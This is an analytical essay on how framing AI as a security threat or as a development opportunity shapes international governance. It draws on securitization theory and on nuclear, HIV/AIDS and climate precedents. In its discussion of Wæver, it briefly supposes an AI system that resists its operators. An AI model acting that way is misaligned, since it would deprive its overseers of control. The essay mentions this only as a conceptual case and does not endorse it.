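# Framing AI as a Security Threat or as a Development Opportunity: What Each Does to International Governance

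## Securitization theory and the two ways of framing AI

In political science, framing means presenting an issue so that some features stand out and some responses look natural. Governments have framed artificial intelligence in two main ways since they began holding international summits about it in 2023. A security framing presents AI mainly as a danger, either to humanity (global security) or to one state (national security). A development framing presents it mainly as a means to economic growth and better public services, and treats lack of access as the chief harm. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 concentrated on catastrophic risk. By the Paris summit of February 2025 and the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the emphasis had moved to investment and development. Since September 2026 more governments have been talking about risk again, and in November Barbados hosted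 a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown.

How AI is framed matters only if it changes what governments do. For the security framing, political scientists describe such a change with the theory of securitization. In this theory, an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, and the threat justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

### From a claim to an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. Realists, who long dominated security studies, treat a threat as an objective fact, such as an army on the border, and ask how a state should meet it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde ask how people come to treat something as a threat, without judging whether the threat is real.

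Securitization starts when a securitizing actor, usually a political leader or senior official, claims that something faces an existential threat, one that will destroy it unless somebody acts soon. The thing that needs protection is called the referent object, and it may be a state, a nation's way of life or humanity. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor is permitted to take extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or spending without the usual debate. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* adds the referent subject, the entity that poses the threat. This addition is useful for AI because speakers who agree that there is a danger often disagree about whether it comes from the system itself, the company that built it, criminals or a rival state.

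Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) uses the philosophy of language to explain why calling something a security problem matters. People do some things by speaking, such as making a promise or naming a ship. In the same way, an official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. The claim has force because survival comes before everything else. If the state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, its health budget and school reform no longer matter, so the threat goes to the top of the agenda and the usual bargaining stops.

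Presenting an issue as a security threat is only a securitizing move until the audience accepts the claim. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This was a prominent securitizing move, but it would have become a successful securitization only if people with the power to take exceptional measures had accepted the claim and used it to justify those measures.

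The 1998 book lists three "facilitating conditions" that make a securitizing move more likely to succeed. Stritzel (2007) counts them among the theory's foundations but finds the theory as a whole vague and internally inconsistent. First, the speaker should follow the plot of a security story, with a threat, a point of no return and a way out. Second, the speaker should hold a position of authority. Third, the alleged threat should have features that people readily find alarming, as tanks do. AI fits this third condition poorly, since a dangerous capability inside a company's data centre is much harder to see than a tank.

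### Audiences, settings and routines

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made securitization depend on the audience's acceptance but said little about who the audience is. Williams called the concept of audience "radically underdeveloped", and Wæver himself has conceded that it needs a better definition. It is also unclear how to observe acceptance. *‘Securitization’ revisited* cites Jackson, who studied trafficking in Central Asia and proposed a change of policy as the sign. But policies change by degrees, so the proposal leaves open how much change is enough. Floyd (2019), in *Framework*, notes that scholars still dispute the point, with some holding that the right language completes a securitization and others also requiring action.

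A speaker may also face several audiences at once. Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a speaker. Roe separates moral support from formal support, and the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows why the distinction matters. Tony Blair never won over public opinion, but Parliament, the audience that could enable the policy, voted in favour, and the invasion went ahead.

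*The collective securitisation of climate change* (Morsut and Rhinard, 2025) treats an international organisation as the actor and its member states as the audience. Since the same diplomats sit in several organisations, approval in one can carry over to another. The paper traces this through 388 United Nations and European Union documents. The UN first presented climate change as a long-term risk to manage, and the EU took up that approach and later brought the language of threat back into the UN. Wording about AI is likely to spread between summits in a similar way, since the host of one is a guest at the next.

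Thierry Balzacq makes the broader objection that securitization depends on context. He argues that speakers use metaphors, analogies, images, stereotypes and emotions as well as the word "security", and that these persuade only where the audience can connect them to something it already fears. Scholars still disagree about whether the word has power of its own or gets it from the speaker and the occasion. Balzacq's position seems stronger, and one of Wæver's own cases helps to show why. Communist governments in Central and Eastern Europe had for decades invoked order and security to put down dissent. In 1989 this stopped working, because the ruling elites had lost confidence in themselves and nobody wanted to invoke them.

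Didier Bigo, a French scholar of policing and borders, focuses on everyday practices instead of speeches. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), which Bigo co-wrote, argues that the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to what politicians say. Police, customs officers, border guards, intelligence services and the companies that work for them make security every day through databases, checks and technical know-how, often without any talk of emergency. Police and military work have grown closer since the 1970s, which the paper attributes less to a dramatic change in crime than to struggles between agencies over territory and budgets. A researcher who read only the declarations of AI summits could therefore miss a good deal, because a government can make AI a national security matter by moving the testing of models to an intelligence agency, without any minister giving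 a speech.

### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

The 1998 model distinguishes emergency politics from normal politics, and most public warnings about AI fit neither very well. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) addresses the same problem with climate change. Politicians who warn of rising seas typically describe conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precaution, without naming an enemy or asking for emergency powers. Corry called this riskification and treated it as a separate kind of political act, where others had seen a stretched version of securitization.

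Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023) distinguished threat-oriented from risk-oriented securitization in three countries in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) adapted this distinction to AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 American texts, and added ordinary politics as a third category.

| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
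|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct, existential harm to something of value | Conditions that could lead to harm | A matter that governments can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What the audience is asked to allow | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs |

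Morsut and Rhinard offer three ways to tell threat from risk in practice. The first is language, which is dramatic and urgent for threats but concerned with vulnerabilities and monitoring for risks. The second is whom governments rely on: high political and military authorities for threats, technical experts for risks. The third is tools, since risk managers work with models, guidelines and assessment matrices.

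AI regulation needs less securitization than the rhetoric suggests, according to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have comparable duties, which governments imposed without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think securitization would probably have to come first if a government or an intergovernmental agency were to register, monitor and control every system above a given capability. Where they draw the line is debatable, because aviation authorities already routinely certify every type of airliner before it carries passengers. International control is perhaps the harder step, because few states give an outside body that kind of power in ordinary times.

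Framing an issue as a risk can also do harm. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, studied how four cities, Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen, prepare for floods and heavy rain. Experts using models and monitoring dominated the work, which took the political questions out of climate adaptation in all four cities. The lack of urgency may also have held back more ambitious change. Rhinard and colleagues found something similar at national level in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, where officials practised risk-oriented securitization and presented it as business as usual. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still prefer framing AI as a risk rather than a threat, because rival states can cooperate on a risk more easily, and they hope AI will then move into ordinary politics. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure which framing had produced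 more cooperation.

### When the referent object is humanity

The question of whose survival is at stake is separate from whether the speaker talks of threat or risk. Securitization theory at first concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because such groups easily see one another as enemies and partly because it is hard to find an audience for claims made on behalf of all humanity. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver looked beyond these groups to macrosecuritizations, which are securitizations on a global scale that give many smaller ones a common focus. The standard example is the Cold War, which connected dozens of local conflicts and national fears to a single story about East and West.

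Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction as threat-based, with humanity as the referent object. The statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, also speak for humanity, but they ask for research and a prudent international regime, which makes them risk-based. *Securitisation Theory*, an introductory text from E-International Relations, recommends asking whose security any such claim concerns, since speakers often call a danger global when some people are far more exposed to it than others. A delegate from a country with no large AI company and no reliable power grid might well ask whose security the warnings about extinction concern.

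National and global securitization can help each other. If a government makes domestic developers build in safeguards because it fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, every other country becomes a little safer too. If Washington makes American companies guard the weights of their best models (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy them) because it fears China, the weights also become harder for criminals to steal. But if a government mainly fears that a rival will build the most powerful system first, the same national framing leads to a race. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells even imagine a pre-emptive strike on a rival's data centres. Because no world government can act for humanity, macrosecuritization needs the great powers to agree, and Nathan Sears traced earlier failures to their rivalry. So for AI, a good deal depends on whether a national security speech presents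 a shared danger or a rival country as the threat.

### Wæver's case for less security

Many people who care about a neglected problem want governments to treat it as a security issue. Wæver thinks this is often unwise. In his view, more security is not always better, because people who face no threat don't think in terms of security at all. Calling a problem a security issue means admitting that it is grave enough for emergency treatment. It also hands the problem to the state and its elites, who can use the label for their own ends. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!" Moving an issue from emergency treatment back to ordinary bargaining is called desecuritization.

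Détente, the easing of the Cold War in the 1970s, was the model. Willy Brandt's West German government accepted Europe's existing order as a first step toward changing it. Once Eastern governments felt less threatened, they had fewer excuses to treat trade, travel and human rights as attacks on the state. Wæver claims only that this made the revolutions of 1989 easier, not that it caused them.

Wæver granted that the label "environmental security", which campaigners began using in the 1980s, mobilises people. But he argued that security politics had always dealt with opponents who act on purpose, whereas pollution is mostly unintended, and that the label invites the state to lead the defence. Both points apply to AI, though unevenly. A criminal who misuses a model is an opponent in the traditional sense, while a company that releases a faulty model is more like a polluter. An AI system that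 resists its operators fits neither description, and people disagree about whether it can be said to have a will.

Wæver's case for ordinary politics is weakest when a danger really is close and lethal, because ordinary politics is slow and a state that insists on normal procedure may act too late. The Copenhagen School declines to judge whether threats are real, so its theory cannot determine whether AI deserves emergency treatment, which depends on facts about AI.

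### What the development framing asks for

Securitization scholars have not dissected the development framing in the same way, but the same questions apply to it. People, public services and firms should benefit, especially in the Global South. This term covers the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, which do not act as one bloc. The harm is exclusion, because a country that lacks computing power, electricity, data in its own languages or trained people may fall further behind. The remedies are finance, shared computing centres, training, and models that anyone may download and adapt. Authority goes to ministries of digital affairs, planning, finance and industry, to development banks, and to the companies that sell chips, cloud services and models, while home affairs ministries and intelligence services have little part.

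In the scheme above, most of this belongs to ordinary politics. An example is the speech that Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, gave at an event on AI and sustainable development in September 2024. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found in it no enemy, no military language and no referent object in need of protection, though they don't present it as an example of ordinary politics.

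The two framings can overlap, as when a minister says that a nation without its own AI will lose its independence. This is a securitizing move in the language of development. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg treated development as part of security, which they defined by four goals: survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver objected that such a definition makes everything good a form of security and leaves the word meaningless. His objection applies to AI. If "security" covers both cheap computing power and protection from engineered pathogens, the word can't help us compare the effects of emphasising one or the other.

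The development framing also has a blind spot. If the main harm is that people lack AI, harm done by AI looks like a side effect for somebody else to handle, and a rule that slows its spread looks like part of the problem. A government can hold both framings at once, but the one that shapes its agenda and budget matters most.

### Four consequences and how to observe them

Legitimacy is the degree to which people regard an arrangement as rightful. Its indicator combines whom the organisers consulted before settling the text with who endorsed it afterwards. Endorsement alone is weak evidence, because governments sign many statements that require nothing of them. Roe's distinction between formal and moral support is also useful here, since a declaration can have the formal support of ministers but little moral support among the people they represent.

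Authority means the power to decide, and its indicator is the body that makes the decision, which may be a defence ministry, a technical institute, the UN General Assembly or the staff of the government hosting the next summit. Budgets and staff are better evidence of authority than titles. Bigo's advice about routines applies here.

Inclusion concerns which states take part, and measuring it requires separate counts of the states that attend, draft and sign. A summit can host many delegations from Africa and the Caribbean after officials from a few rich countries have finished the text. Counting attendance would make that summit look inclusive, while counting the states that proposed or changed wording would not.

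The last consequence is whether binding safety measures become more or less feasible. A binding measure creates a legal obligation, unlike a declaration or a voluntary commitment. Feasibility is hard to observe directly, so the indicator is how far texts have moved on four points: whether they create legal obligations, state precisely who must do what and by when, allow someone to check compliance, and penalize breaches. A text can be strong on one point and weak on another. For example, a treaty can be legally binding but too vague for anyone to break, and a voluntary pledge can be precise enough to become law later.

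These four may not improve together. A small group of powerful states may find it easier to write strict rules, but most of the world would have no part in writing them, while a meeting of all states may agree on very little. Anyone who claims that one framing is "better" for governance therefore has to specify which of the four it improves.

### Does the framing do any work?

A rival explanation for everything securitization theory attributes to framing is that governments decide what they want for other reasons and then choose words to match. Officials may talk more about investment after an election brings in a party that dislikes regulation, or more about safety after an AI system causes a serious incident. A country that wants data centres may host a summit about them. On this account, framing reflects what governments already want, and changing the framing would not change the policy.

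Some findings suggest that framing alone does not determine policy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, notes that all three describe AI as a threat in similar terms but govern it differently. It attributes the difference to the different institutions that turn talk of threat into administration. Barquet and colleagues describe three things that can alter or block a securitization before it takes hold: how a government divides responsibilities, settled ideas about danger, and networks of established interests such as industry. Framing still matters, since talk of threat may explain why AI came to presidents' attention at all, while institutions explain how governments then handled it.

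The order of events can help separate the two accounts. If a government changes its language first and its policy later, with no election, incident or commercial deal in between, the framing account gains some support. If a new minister or an accident comes first and both language and policy change within weeks, interests and events are enough to explain both. Comparisons also help. If interests and events drive policy, two governments with similar interests that face the same incident should act alike even if they describe it differently. Likewise, a government whose interests stay the same should keep the same policy when a new summit host changes the theme.

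The most direct evidence comes from drafts, minutes and voting records, where these are public. They can show whether a state that had resisted a proposal accepted it after someone presented it differently, and whether its officials gave that as the reason. It would also be evidence that framing matters if a government kept commitments it had made in the language of safety even after they came to conflict with its interests. Public speeches are poor evidence either way, because both accounts predict that speeches and policies will match.

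### One cyber risk in three descriptions

Suppose a company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in the software hospitals run and write code to exploit them.

A defence minister describes this as a threat, warning that a hostile state will use such models to shut down the nation's hospitals and may do so soon. The natural response is to keep the company's test results secret, bar foreign users, give the intelligence services first access and prepare to retaliate. Few people outside government have a say. Allies join, while other states learn of the rules when their access ends. The rules can be strict and quick because export controls come with penalties, but they bind only those whom one state can reach, and no rival will let that state's inspectors in. If the minister spoke for humanity, the logical remedy would be a worldwide ban on such models with inspection, which would need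 the consent of the great powers.

A hospital regulator describes the same model as a risk. Old software and cheap attack tools make failures more likely, and the regulator can estimate by how much. On this view, developers should test models before release and give the people who repair software first access. Hospitals should report attacks within a fixed time and keep offline backups. Regulators and standards bodies gain authority, and their rules can be precise and verifiable, so this framing probably gives binding measures their best chance. It is weaker on inclusion, because a country with no laboratory to test models will have little to contribute when experts draft the tests.

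The digital minister of a poor country sees the cyber risk from an AI model as a development problem. Hospitals there run ten-year-old software, nobody on the staff knows how to protect it, and the tools that could help cost too much. The minister asks for subsidised defensive tools, training and a regional centre that can send help after an attack. Digital and finance ministries, development banks and software vendors take charge. Such a programme would attract many states, would probably rest on voluntary pledges, and would put no duty on the company that built the model.

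All three officials would agree on repairs and backups but disagree about who may use the model. The defence minister wants a short list of people with security clearance, the regulator wants a longer list of vetted defenders, and the digital minister wants the model in every clinic that needs it. Each new user, however, gives attackers one more place they could steal it from.

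## Nuclear energy, HIV/AIDS and climate change: three earlier cases

Governments had to choose between security and development framings long before AI. Nuclear energy had both from the start, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty combined them. HIV/AIDS had been a health and development problem for almost twenty years when the UN Security Council took it up in 2000. Since 2007 several governments have tried to put climate change on the Council's agenda too, but have mostly failed.

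### Nuclear energy: from the Baruch Plan to a treaty

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. In December the Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its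 own bomb.

Baruch's speech was a securitizing move on behalf of humanity that presented a point of no return and a way out. Soviet leaders, its most important audience, did not accept it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them try to explain the failure. Boudreaux and colleagues think Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe add the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. These explanations are compatible. The plan asked the Soviet Union, the weaker power, to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb.

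In December 1953 President Eisenhower tried a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. He began with the destructive power of the new weapons but moved on to electricity, medicine and agriculture, and proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to military use. Countries that had no say in the Baruch negotiations now had a reason to join. The drawback became clear in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

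The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 combined the security and development approaches. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together, but they needed the signatures of states without nuclear weapons. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had asked for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Mexico and other non-nuclear members of the disarmament committee in Geneva then pressed for stronger articles on disarmament and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

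The terms are in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office). Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Four articles carry the bargain:

- Under Article II, all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them.
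- Under Article III, those same states accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. They must start negotiating a safeguards agreement by a fixed deadline and bring it into force within eighteen months of starting. Exporters may not supply them with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards apply. Inspections must also avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of the parties.
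- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties that are able to help others must do so, with "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world".
- Under Article VI, every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

All four create legal obligations, but they differ on the other three points that make a measure binding in practice.

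| | Articles II and III | Article IV | Article VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | States without nuclear weapons | Mainly states with technology to share | In practice, the five nuclear powers |
| Precision | High, with deadlines | Low: no amounts or dates | Low: "good faith", "an early date" |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | Nobody | Nobody |
| What follows a breach | The IAEA can report the state to the Security Council | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

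The five nuclear powers are also the permanent, veto-holding members of the Security Council. The treaty's preamble makes humanity the referent object, with its reference to the devastation that nuclear war would bring upon "all mankind". But Article X lets any party put its own interests first by leaving on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

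By most measures the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has worked. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that the 1970s might see 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) reports 191 parties. American and Soviet security guarantees also helped by making a bomb less attractive to many allies. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

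### The complaint that one side did not pay

Non-nuclear states have complained for decades that they kept their half of the bargain and the nuclear powers did not. An InDepthNews article cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion that negotiations under Article VI must lead to disarmament, and the five powers' "unequivocal undertaking" in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. The nuclear powers can answer that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But most of those cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow, outside the treaty, and all five powers still have arsenals.

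Indonesia, speaking for the treaty's members in the mostly developing-country Non-Aligned Movement, asked that efforts against proliferation run parallel to disarmament (*Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). A year earlier, the Movement had blamed the lack of progress on "misguided notions, including strategic stability". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, has made a similar argument, calling it "simply wrong" for nuclear states to expect others to keep their promises regardless (Inter Press Service, 2026).

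The treaty's members meet every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence about Iran. The American delegation insisted on keeping it, but Iran refused to accept it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

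The unequal bargain explains only part of this. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over one regional issue. Disarmament was a more direct cause of failure at the fourth conference, in 1990, according to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*. Still, the Iranian dispute is partly about the bargain. Iran says that two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities under international safeguards, while Western governments point to the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Six months after the 2026 conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, all three parts of the bargain.

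### HIV/AIDS: attention, money and Elbe's dilemma

On 10 January 2000 the American vice-president, Al Gore, chaired a Security Council session on AIDS in Africa, the first time the Council had debated a health problem as a matter of peace and security. Gore argued that the disease weakened the institutions that hold a society together, including armies and peacekeeping forces.

The result was Resolution 1308, which the Council adopted unanimously that July. It stressed that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security", cautious wording that described a risk more than a threat. Most of the text concerned peacekeepers. The Council asked the Secretary-General to improve their training on HIV prevention, and encouraged governments to offer their troops voluntary and confidential testing. The resolution created no legal duty to pay for treatment, and it acknowledged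 the roles of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, the UN bodies that normally deal with such matters.

Annual spending on AIDS in low- and middle-income countries nevertheless rose from under 2 billion dollars in 2001 to around 10 billion in 2007. Governments and private donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and in 2003 President Bush launched an American programme worth 15 billion dollars over five years.

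It is hard to say how much of this came from the security framing. Bush presented the American programme as "a work of mercy". Activists had campaigned for years, and in 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla made treatment in Africa look affordable by offering a combination of AIDS drugs for about a dollar a day, when the usual price was more than 10,000 dollars a year. Tuberculosis and malaria also got money from the Global Fund, although neither had been the subject of a Security Council resolution. The Council probably helped bring AIDS to the attention of presidents and foreign ministers, but that explains at most part of the increase.

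Stefan Elbe, who studies the politics of global health, weighed the benefits and dangers of calling HIV/AIDS a security threat in a 2006 article, *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* He thought security language could raise awareness and bring in badly needed resources. But it could also shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first, because those are the people who keep a state secure. Aid justified by a donor's national interest can also end when that interest does. And calling the illness a threat could make people see its carriers as threatening, after decades of work against that stigma. Elbe saw this as a dilemma and did not tell campaigners to drop the language, but he wanted those who used it to know the dangers.

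His fears came true only in part. Authority over the new money went mostly to health agencies, and recipient countries and non-governmental organisations got seats on the Global Fund's board. That may be because the securitization was mild, since the Council had only described the epidemic as a security risk, given some advice about peacekeepers, and left the rest to others.

The evidence that AIDS threatened security turned out to be weaker than advocates had thought. Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins reviewed it for the UN's AIDS programme in 2006 and found that some widely repeated figures on infection in African armies had little evidence behind them. The state collapses that some analysts had predicted also did not happen. Treatment may have prevented some of them, so the warnings were not necessarily foolish. But a campaign that depends on a security claim is vulnerable if the claim fails,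 even when the suffering has not eased.

### Climate change: the wrong room

Britain brought climate change to the Security Council on 17 April 2007, with its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, presiding. Britain argued that drought, flooding and migration would cause wars, and that the Council should consider the causes of war before fighting begins.

Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN), objected that the Council was encroaching on the work of other UN bodies. China added that the Council lacked the expertise and was the wrong place for a decision that needed wide participation. These governments accepted that climate change was serious, but they were concerned about who would decide how to respond. Every state has a seat in the General Assembly and in negotiations under the 1992 climate convention, which gives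 rich countries greater responsibilities. The Council has fifteen members, and five of them, including some of the largest emitters, can veto its resolutions.

Developing countries were divided, however. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific island states, compared the danger of climate change to the danger that guns and bombs pose to larger nations. Namibia's delegate likened greenhouse gas emissions to low-intensity chemical or biological warfare. A country that may lose its territory to the sea faces a literal threat to its survival, and states take such threats to the Council. The debate ended without a resolution.

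In December 2021 Ireland and Niger put forward a draft Security Council resolution that would have made climate a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict and asked the Secretary-General for a report on the security risks. More than a hundred UN members co-sponsored it. On 13 December twelve of the fifteen Council members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained.

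The sponsors argued that the Council already sent peacekeepers to places such as the Sahel, where drought and the loss of grazing land feed violence, and should plan for these effects. They said the draft would not interfere with the climate negotiations. Russia replied that the draft drew an automatic link between climate and conflict, turned a scientific and economic question into a political one, and distracted attention from the real causes of wars. India said the draft would move decisions from a forum where all states agree by consensus to one that does not reflect developing countries' interests. India also wanted rich countries to pay much more for climate action, and China asked them to deliver the finance they had promised.

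National interests explain much of this. Russia sells oil and gas, and India wants room for its economy to grow. But Kenya, Niger, Tunisia, Mexico, Viet Nam and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines all voted yes, so not all of the Global South shared the objection about the forum. Russia had also accepted a claim about one region, though it rejected the general principle. In 2017 the Council unanimously adopted a resolution on the Lake Chad region that recognised the effects of climate change on stability there.

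Binding rules on climate came from the slower forum. The Paris Agreement of 2015 obliges nearly every state to submit a climate plan and report on it, but each state chooses its own target. The obligation is weak and participation is very wide, which is almost the reverse of what the Security Council could have produced.

### Sears on why great powers fail to act

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, tried to explain why states so rarely take extraordinary action for humanity as a whole. He defended his dissertation at Toronto in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared (Lecavalier 2023). Its abstract is in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. In Sears's account, the leaders of the great powers hear two competing stories, one in which humanity is in danger and the great powers must act together, and another in which the nation is in danger from a rival. When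 the national story prevails, leaders fear "the Other" more than the common threat.

Sears studied the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the distribution of power was, how much influence domestic groups with their own security claims had over the state, and what leaders believed.

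The Baruch Plan fits this theory very well. The American nuclear monopoly was bound to end, so power was about to shift, and the two leaders who mattered were unconvinced. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article that builds on Sears, describes Truman as "only half persuaded" and says that Stalin apparently never considered international control.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a harder test. According to Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023), Sears counted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the threats on which the great powers had agreed. He counted international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI among the cases where they had not. The NPT is therefore a success in this scheme, but the reason for the agreement is doubtful. In the summer of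 1968 Soviet tanks entered Prague and American troops were fighting in Vietnam, so the superpowers were still rivals. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported in Hatz's review, offer the plainer explanation that once each superpower could destroy the other, both saw an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Moscow especially did not want West Germany to have one.

If that is right, the national story can also bring rivals together when they fear the same third parties. The NPT did not need every great power to agree, since France and China stayed outside it until 1992. Sears's theory is about great powers, so it leaves out the other signatories, who got Articles IV and VI in return for their consent. The great powers agreed in the NPT to restrain others, but Sears counts a ban that would have restrained the great powers themselves among the failures.

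The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them for all its parties. The convention has 190 parties, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, but no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, so Belfield doubts that the convention should count as a success. He suggests that the limits on anti-ballistic missiles were a better example of great-power cooperation. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) finds that tension among key players now hinders compliance and enforcement under the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties.

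In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov attribute failed macrosecuritization more to the system of sovereign states than to rivalry. Comparing the atomic talks of the 1940s with the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, they find that policy makers tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as a lasting condition instead of an emergency. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) argues that by the time people agreed the bomb threatened humanity, armies, alliances and budgets had already grown up around it. Deterrence also makes a large war less likely in any one year but leaves later generations to face the eventual catastrophe, so no government has much reason to abandon it.

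All of these writers want the great powers to act for humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would define humanity and its interests. They fear that a "global security elite" would do so within existing international hierarchies, and that powerful states would pass off their own interests as everyone's. India made much the same complaint about the Security Council, and critics of the NPT make it too. Hobson and Corry do not say how to stop an urgent global danger without some such elite, and the Baruch Plan shows that waiting for equal partners can mean no agreement at all.

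### What carries over to AI

The nuclear analogy is popular in AI policy, but critics have found many flaws in it. Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium, which are physical, scarce and radioactive, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone can copy once somebody publishes its weights. Governments built the first bombs, while private companies build the leading AI models. AI also changes faster than international institutions usually do. The NPT, for example, came 22 years after the Baruch Plan.

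Defenders of the nuclear analogy say chips can play the role that uranium plays in nuclear controls. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods on one international control list, whereas only one to three companies control many steps in making AI chips. Several proposals for an international AI institution rely on this bottleneck. Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if computing power stops being the main driver of progress or developers learn to train models across many scattered sites. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on them do nothing about a model that is already public.

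Everyone could see what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, but leaders still disagreed about whether it threatened humanity and what to do about it. Some critics therefore seem to overstate the contrast with AI when they add that Hiroshima gave governments a common understanding of the danger, which they lack for AI. A disaster caused by AI might likewise lead governments to negotiate without reaching an agreement.

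Article IV is the hardest part of the nuclear bargain to copy. Most countries can have cheap electricity or cancer treatment without the means to make a bomb, although peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology do overlap, as India showed in 1974 and the long dispute over Iran's enrichment shows now. With AI, the same model that repairs a hospital's software may also be able to attack it. A promise to share the technology with everyone could spread the danger along with the benefit, so an AI bargain might have to offer supervised access, computing power or money instead of the most capable models. Developing countries may reasonably see that as a worse deal than Article IV.

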